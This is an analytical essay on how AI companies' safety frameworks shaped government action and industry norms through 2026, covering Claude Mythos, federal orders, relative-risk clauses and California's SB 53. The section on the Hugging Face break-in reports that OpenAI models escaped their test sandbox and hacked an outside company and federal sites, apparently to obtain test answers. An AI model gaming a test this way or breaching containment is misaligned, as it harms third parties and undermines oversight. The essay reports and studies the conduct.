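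That convenience can hide how weak the evidence is. Anthropic had acted only as a precaution, but the California Report presented its uncertainty as part of a growing body of evidence. The report also says that the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which reverses Anthropic's meaning. The two statements from February predate the March draft, so they cannot show that the evidence had grown since then. One of the most striking figures in the passage, that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, did not depend on a framework's threshold.

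Bommasani and colleagues were wary of relying on companies for evidence. Their historical cases include the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and the energy industry, whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. They did not accuse AI companies of the same behavior, but they advised governments to have third parties verify the companies' claims while still drawing on their expertise.

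It is harder to show that any of this changed a decision. The scholars took no position on particular bills. They had circulated a draft two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it probably strengthened a case they were already making. Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. He had commissioned the study when he vetoed the first bill and, regardless of Anthropic's test results, was probably looking for a law he could accept.

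### Anthropic's verdict

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its plan to use thresholds to build agreement about risk had not worked out in practice, "although there was some of this effect". It attributed the shortfall partly to the ambiguity of its test results.

Anthropic also blamed politics, because governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first and discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It still thought it could get governments to engage, but only as a long-term project. It no longer expected them to engage on their own as models became more capable or crossed thresholds.

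Six weeks later Anthropic announced a model that alarmed officials in Washington almost at once.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with very little human help. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited group of partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first.

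Anthropic held the model back after a test revealed a danger, but it says in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that framework, the company had assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and the automation of research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. An official who read only that assessment would have thought that fairly little had changed, because the alarming results were in a separate chapter on cybersecurity.

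Standard tests contributed little even to that chapter. Mythos solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from a public benchmark in each of ten attempts, so Anthropic decided the benchmark was no longer informative enough. Outside testers learned more from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos was the first leading model to complete it. The most persuasive evidence came from real software, because a program's maintainers can check a reported flaw themselves. Nobody can check a claim about biological weapons so directly, which may be why the Mythos results convinced people in a way that Anthropic's biological results had not.

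The framework may still have helped indirectly. It had given Anthropic practice in testing models and writing up the results, and it required some public account of how a much more capable model changed the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company did not publish this account when the framework required it. Whether that is correct depends on when Anthropic first deployed the model.

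An Anthropic official says in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the company briefed senior people across the US government on what Mythos could do in attack and defence before any outsider received the model. Those discussions included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks. Government organisations also tested the model. Later in April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to congressional staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) describes sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and another for members of the House Homeland Security Committee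 about a week later.

The company was in open conflict with the administration at the time. Earlier that year, it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply chain risk, and the White House had told agencies to phase out its products. Officials took the briefings anyway, which suggests they found the information valuable.

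### The federal response to Mythos

Until then the administration had mostly treated AI regulation as an obstacle to growth. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order under which models with serious security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the first time the administration had explored government review of models before release.

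Taken literally, Hassett was describing a compulsory review, but that requirement was dropped during drafting. A May draft reportedly proposed a voluntary 90-day review, according to the law firm King & Spalding. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had telephoned the president.

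Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. It also instructs the Treasury and the security agencies to form a clearinghouse with the industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

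The scheme resembles an if-then commitment in which the government sets the threshold, so its drafters may have borrowed the idea from company frameworks. But the order does not mention those frameworks, and Project Glasswing is at least as likely a source. Anthropic had just shown a model to the government and then to selected partners.

The administration soon went further than its own order. On 12 June, ten days after disclaiming any general power of clearance, it issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models.

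CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, so they cannot be a result of the June order. Mythos may have hastened them, but the evidence for that is mostly the timing. The AI Action Plan, which NIST cited, had already called in July 2025 for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of such models.

CSIS makes the best case that disclosure can move even a reluctant government. It finds that the administration became significantly more concerned about the safety of frontier models after the restricted release of Mythos, and that its resistance to regulation has limits. CSIS argues that these limits appear when a model crosses a capability threshold that existing voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate". If that is right, Mythos is good evidence that disclosure can move governments, but poor evidence that frameworks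 can. The reaction to Mythos is also compatible with Anthropic's February verdict, which was about thresholds the company had fixed in advance, because officials reacted even though Anthropic's formal assessment still put catastrophic risk at low.

Anthropic's framework probably gave the government some weeks of warning at most. Thousands of flaws in everyday software are hard to overlook, and the companies that had to repair them would have raised the matter with federal agencies before long. A defender of frameworks could reply that Anthropic would not have tested the model so thoroughly, or gone to the government so early, without the habits its policy had built since 2023. That may be true of the early briefings.

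The response may have lowered some risks and raised others. Repairing flaws before criminals find them makes people safer, and the clearinghouse could speed up these repairs. But some officials also saw an opportunity for attack. A person familiar with several intelligence agencies told Nextgov/FCW that the agencies wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find vulnerabilities in networks. Agencies are known to keep some flaws secret for their own operations, which leaves other users of the software exposed. The restriction on non-citizens may keep Mythos from some attackers, but it can also keep the model from foreign defenders. PPC Land reports that, the day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission had confirmed an agreement to gain access to the model.

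### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three months after Mythos, officials learned about a dangerous ability because models had used it on a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

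Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which took place around the weekend of 11 July, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the break-in, the FBI had already heard about it, according to Paganini's (2026) summary of Reuters reporting, *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*. OpenAI said that this reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them, CTech notes, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed to Hugging Face that its agents were responsible roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

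Public reports do not show who first told the White House. Two days after the disclosure, an official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving dates, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, a statement repeated in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's own account (2026) describes working with Hugging Face, outside advisers and its Safety and Security Committee, but does not mention notifying any government.

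Members of Congress had less information. On 31 July, ten days after the disclosure, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing. Their subcommittee oversees civilian cyber defence, but the letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, takes its facts from OpenAI's blog post and from articles in Reuters, Wired and Business Insider.

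There is no sign that any of these people learned of the incident through a framework. OpenAI wrote that it would bring the incident to the groups that oversee its Preparedness Framework after finishing its review, so the framework's role would follow the disclosure. The news does not seem to have reached them through a legal requirement either. A California emergency official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

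A stronger promise to notify the government would have made little difference in the first days, if Reuters is right that OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing. It could matter more when there is no outside victim. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion, and the company had a reason to publish what it found. If the agents had broken into only OpenAI's own computers, officials would have depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell them. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others may have had failures without disclosing them.

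At least one government body already knew about the underlying ability. Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, before the disclosure, and OpenAI cited the institute's results as showing that such models were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. The incident also showed that models might use this ability against a company nobody had told them to attack, and that their developer might take days to find out. These two facts mattered more politically.

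Within days, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Regulators in Brussels later asked questions too. No company's announcement about a biological threshold had prompted a comparable response in Congress.

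In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's framework, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were ready. Constantin described the model as only near the threshold. In either case, a threshold that the company had set in advance led it to tell the public, including officials, about a dangerous ability before release. Frameworks were meant to inform governments in this way. It is hard to say how much notice officials would have taken without the break-in, which had already shown them what the warning meant.

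The federal arrangements for receiving such warnings were still unfinished. The June order had given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, but in September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the scheme had no standard for reporting incidents publicly. Sources also told Axios that basic questions remained open, including how developers should approach the government before releasing a model. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had targeted federal websites too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that they had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department site.

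## How frameworks spread norms among developers

A safety framework governs only the company that wrote it. Its supporters hoped it would also change how rival companies behave by creating a norm, a practice that developers follow partly because other developers follow it and expect them to. Testing models would not be a norm in this sense if every company did it only to satisfy its own customers.

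People who credit frameworks with creating norms often treat three claims as one: that frameworks have spread, that early adopters caused the spread, and that the resulting norm stops companies from doing things they would otherwise do. The first claim is easy to document. The other two are harder to establish, because a company can adopt a framework for its own reasons and then behave much as it did before.

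### Who adopted a framework, and when

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the first to follow Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's framework came next, in May 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR lists Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. These include companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, as well as long-established firms, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that were not founded out of concern about AI.

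No Chinese company is on that list. In December 2024, however, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which strongly resembled what companies elsewhere had agreed to. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of these commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had done what they promised there. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, did publish a detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The idea has therefore reached China, but chiefly through a research laboratory rather than the companies whose models compete most directly with American ones.

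### Whether the early adopters caused the spread

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both done so "within a few months". That is a fair description of OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Its framework appeared four days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised governments that they would publish one. Google DeepMind had presumably been working on it for some time, but the summit gave the company a good reason to finish. The later adopters had an official deadline in early 2025, and most of them published that year.

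Shared advice could also explain the resemblance. METR and Karnofsky were promoting the idea of these frameworks in 2023. If the same people persuaded two companies separately, the companies would produce similar documents even if neither had read the other's. OpenAI had been testing for dangerous capabilities before any framework existed, and it presented its own framework as a summary of what it had learned from releasing models.

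There is some documentary evidence of copying. A footnote in the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists two rivals' texts, Anthropic's policy updates and OpenAI's revised framework, among those that informed it. But it also lists METR's comparison of frameworks, a British government document on emerging safety practices and the reports of the Frontier Model Forum. Because the footnote dates from 2026, it can't show what anyone was reading in 2024. Much of the influence is now collective. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is publishing a series of technical reports meant to help companies carry out their frameworks in more similar ways.

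Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic probably did shape the content of those frameworks, but it seems to have had less influence on their timing. If Anthropic had published nothing, METR's proposal would still have appeared a week later and the governments would still have held their summits. Anthropic probably brought OpenAI's framework forward by some months and gave officials a working example of what to ask for. For the nine companies that came later, the promise made at Seoul seems to have been the larger cause, though officials might have asked for something vaguer if no company had written a framework first.

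### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Whatever companies' reasons for publishing safety frameworks, a norm can restrain them only if the frameworks require something of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines most closely whether they do. The researchers work, or worked, at SaferAI, which rates companies' management of AI risk. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored all twelve frameworks on each one.

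Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, without inventing anything new.

That gap counts heavily against the idea of a race to the top. If companies matched one another's best practices, the typical framework would sit close to the imaginary one. The shortfall is also greatest where copying should be easiest:

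| Part of the framework | Best practice of all twelve combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Analysing the risks of a new technology may require new science, but governance mostly means deciding who is responsible for what, which other industries worked out long ago. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, provided for an executive to oversee compliance. Two years later, Anthropic was still the only one of the twelve companies to describe such a role in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

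The general shape of a framework and its least demanding parts did spread. All twelve companies explain how they may revise the text. According to METR, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording creates a weak norm, because rivals and critics can hardly hold a company to a promise if they cannot tell when it has broken it.

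The scoring standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies wrote down, so the scores don't reflect whether a company does more than it promises or ignores its own framework.

### Promises to the White House

An older set of promises, the voluntary commitments of 2023, gives some idea of how far companies do what they say. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a rubric and used public information to score how far each company had carried them out. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent.

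Norms might explain this ranking. The six companies meet regularly to discuss safety and know that their peers are watching, and they kept their promises better than Apple, which is outside the group. All six also have safety frameworks, while Apple is not among the twelve companies that had published one by the end of 2025. But the six are also rich, build leading models and attract far more scrutiny of their AI than Apple does, and any of these factors might produce the same ranking.

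The scores are also rough. The commitments were often too vague to establish exactly what would satisfy them, and two years later, what companies had done was still highly uncertain from the public record. The White House had set up no way to check. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little, or that it published little about what it did. Still, the gap between 83 and 13 per cent counts against the hope that a promise alone will hold companies to a standard.

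### How a lower standard spreads

Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. The most important is the relative-risk clause, which applies when a developer's competitors release comparably dangerous models.

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, and both filter out such requests even though this annoys some paying customers. Developer C then releases an equally capable model with hardly any filter. A's managers may argue that removing their filter would do almost no additional harm, because an attacker it stops will simply use C's model. Once they remove it, B's managers can make the same argument for removing theirs, citing two unfiltered models. Each company may be right that its own decision adds little harm. But if C later repairs its filter, A and B can each cite the other as a reason to leave theirs off, and an attacker who might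 have had no model to use can then use either of theirs.

METR had suggested an exception of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy contained a very narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened it to cover cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards in response, it would also press the US government to regulate.

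OpenAI followed in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would do so only if the overall level of risk did not rise. In its current framework, Google DeepMind routinely considers other developers' models when judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It may also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others give to similar models.

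An emergency exception at one company has thus become an ordinary consideration at another. METR had wanted any company using the exception to admit the danger, but Google DeepMind's passage does not require this. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk against their competitors. They warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Proving who copied whom is no easier for the exception than for the frameworks themselves, but if Anthropic helped to spread the frameworks, it may also have helped to spread the exception.

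A shared standard can fade without any such clause, as happened with restraint on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes how they gradually reversed these policies between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did.

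### Anthropic withdraws its implied promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would stop if its protections fell short, whatever its rivals did. The third version of the policy dropped that wording.

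Williams and Freund, who research AI governance, explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and allow itself to lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections, but its plan to secure future models against theft by hostile states became a recommendation to the whole industry. In return, the company promised regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals it would grade itself against, and a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that proved more effective at a similar cost.

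Karnofsky said that he had never thought promises to pause unilaterally were a good idea. He disagreed with the common view that each AI company would hold back if only it could trust the others to do the same, because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would use a rival's pause to raise money and recruit staff. He also did not expect a pause to alarm governments into action. He argued that it would look like a false alarm as long as the developer could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous.

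Karnofsky also defended the timing of the revision. Anthropic could have kept the promise until it became painful and then invoked its exception, but he feared this would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment without consequences as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred that Anthropic revise the promise openly and in advance.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, thanked Anthropic for its candour but said it had broken promises that people had relied on. He thought this made future trust harder, both among companies and between companies and governments, and would make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the old policy as a set of hard commitments and objected to any loosening. Mowshowitz thought those angry objections had given the commitments their force. He wanted Anthropic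 to say "intends" instead of "committed".

Critics on internet forums argued over what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He agreed that the company should abandon the old policy because he thought it unworkable, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

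One commenter objected that as long as one leading company commits to showing that its models are safe before releasing them, the others look lax, but if no company does, releasing models without that evidence becomes standard industry practice.

That seems right, but the standard was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and an exception had always made its promise conditional. The industry therefore lost an expectation that was probably false. This matters less than losing a reliable promise would have, but it still matters, because managers who fear public embarrassment may behave better under a promise they privately doubt they would keep.

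### What other developers did next

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any new transparency. The first important test came less than eight weeks later, when Google DeepMind revised its framework on 17 April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company mostly tightened it. It began to track some dangers before they reach its main thresholds, and it raised its security standard for models open to misuse by adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The company also wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, which is close to Anthropic's reason for no longer acting alone.

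In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, writing that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Anthropic had acted on the same kind of uncertainty about biological weapons in 2025. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had required safeguards for critical capabilities even while a model is in development. The framework therefore required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

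Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra jobs would stay paused until they met a new security standard. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

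This is the clearest case so far of a developer accepting a real setback because its framework restrained it. In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would pause or significantly slow its development because of such a policy. He may still be right, since two weeks is not long and OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason alongside the Astra results. The case is weaker evidence of a norm, because OpenAI pointed to its own framework, accident and pace of research, and did not suggest that it acted because rivals did the same or expected it to.

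### Competing on what outsiders can see

Karnofsky used to think that in a race to the top, companies would compete over the text of their policies, and that the text would then improve their conduct. He now expects companies to adopt loosely similar policies, and then a few to do something good because they employ people who care about it. The others then feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see. He says the strength of that pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

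Stelling and colleagues' results show that the texts of developers' frameworks have not converged on the best examples. The most encouraging evidence of convergence in practice is the stronger protection against biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied it to new models within a few months in 2025, because none could rule out that its model would help somebody make a weapon. The three companies acted alike even though their frameworks set different thresholds. However, their models were also reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time, so each company may have been responding to its own test results rather than following the others.

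A developer that publishes a safeguards report after a competitor is not necessarily imitating that competitor. Anthropic published its report on its biological protections in May 2025, but OpenAI had already announced in April, according to The Decoder, that it would begin to publish "Safeguards Reports" with its new models.

Risk reports are a fairer test, because Anthropic clearly went first and Karnofsky said he hoped others would follow. In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. By August no rival had matched Anthropic's disclosures about failures in its own safeguards, and human uplift trials had also spread little. Rivals seem more willing to match a filter that may help them avoid a scandal than a disclosure that may cause one.

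This test will soon be harder to run. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's reports contain much of the same information that regulators in California and the European Union now expect, so a company that starts publishing similar reports may simply be obeying the law. Anthropic's commitment to match other companies' better safeguards could provide clearer evidence. If Anthropic adopted a competitor's method and cited that commitment as its reason, outsiders would have a documented case of one company's visible practice changing another's.

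### The calls to slow down

Few people who wrote the early frameworks expected the heads of the leading AI companies to support a slowdown, as they did in the autumn of 2026. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that urged the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

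It is doubtful that this amounts to a norm. The four men had publicly created expectations of one another, but a norm also needs a practice, and they mainly shared a wish for somebody to slow the whole industry. A company can sincerely hold that wish and keep training at full speed until a law is passed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out what such a law might contain, including outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposed a general pause.

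He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and had suspended the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant harm to itself. If the forecasters' estimate is right, the training delay probably doesn't meet that condition.

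Frameworks may have contributed to this. Company policies included risk assessments and outside testing long before Amodei proposed making them compulsory, and his waiting period works much like an if-then commitment. OpenAI's slowdown in August, before the September calls, was partly due to a threshold in its framework.

Anthropic's own conduct, however, suggests that its managers' view of the danger mattered more than the text of its framework. In February it removed its implied promise to pause, yet in November it delayed training, which its policy did not require. An update in April had only clarified that the company was free to pause whenever it saw fit. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay either. Given how fast AI was advancing and the summer's break-ins, company heads would probably have called for some kind of slowdown even if nobody had written a framework, though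 perhaps with a less developed idea of what to ask for.

The calls for slower development also created a legal problem that safety filters had not. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development was an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law allows companies to behave alike if each decides to do so independently, but it forbids rivals to agree to hold back what they sell. A norm about speed is hard to classify under this rule because it works only if each company expects the others to follow it, and the more openly their leaders state that expectation, the more it resembles an agreement.

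Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may lawfully discuss.

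## What California's SB 53 took from company frameworks

Antitrust rules may forbid AI developers to agree on restraint among themselves, but a law can require it of all of them. People who promoted safety frameworks hoped that the frameworks would make such a law possible sooner. Legislators regulating a new technology rarely know which demands are workable. If several companies already do something voluntarily, legislators can copy the companies' wording and point to their practice when someone objects that the task is impossible. Those companies also have less reason to resist a requirement they already meet, and may welcome a law that holds their competitors to it.

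Karnofsky made this argument briefly in February 2026, when he described voluntary practice as a possible floor for regulation. Wildeford had made it at greater length a year earlier in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote from the AI summit in Paris. He compared AI with early aviation, in which airlines adopted technical standards through industry associations and federal regulators later built on them. In AI, he wrote, individual companies start with policies like Anthropic's, groups of companies then make promises to governments, and the practices that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow these practices, legislators can require and expand them.

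Wildeford favored this order mainly because governments often write bad rules when they have to guess. His example is the American law on environmental review, which has delayed clean energy projects for years. But he doubted that AI would allow enough time. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and airlines could learn from each crash, whereas a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

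California's SB 53 is the best test of the argument so far. Governor Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What the act requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any the developer later uses to refine the model. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

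Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies meet the test, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS inferred that the act would cover only those two developers. It seems to cover more, since Anthropic also publishes documents to comply with it.

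The act covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. California's definition includes much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first framework, which addressed thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

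A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

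Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

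The act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. Other employees are not covered by this protection but keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

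A large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a materially misleading statement about it or fails to file a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For the smallest company in this class, with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

These duties began on 1 January 2026, the date given in Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. The act sets no starting date, so it follows California's default rule, under which an ordinary law signed in September takes effect on the following 1 January. CSIS gives January 2027, but the act's dates in that month are deadlines for reports by state agencies.

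### Ten subjects and where they came from

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address. Earlier company frameworks covered most of them, but so did three government texts: the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The company counts below come from METR's comparison of twelve frameworks.

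| Subject in SB 53 | Company frameworks | Earlier government texts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outside standards and best practices | Some, mainly for security | Seoul, as a general promise |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Nine of twelve | Seoul |
| Safeguards based on test results | All twelve, for deployed models | Seoul |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Nine gave conditions for halting deployment | White House and Seoul, for release |
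| Assessment by third parties | Some, often as an option | White House and Seoul |
| Updates to the framework | All twelve | Seoul, in general terms |
| Protection of model weights | Eleven of twelve | All three |
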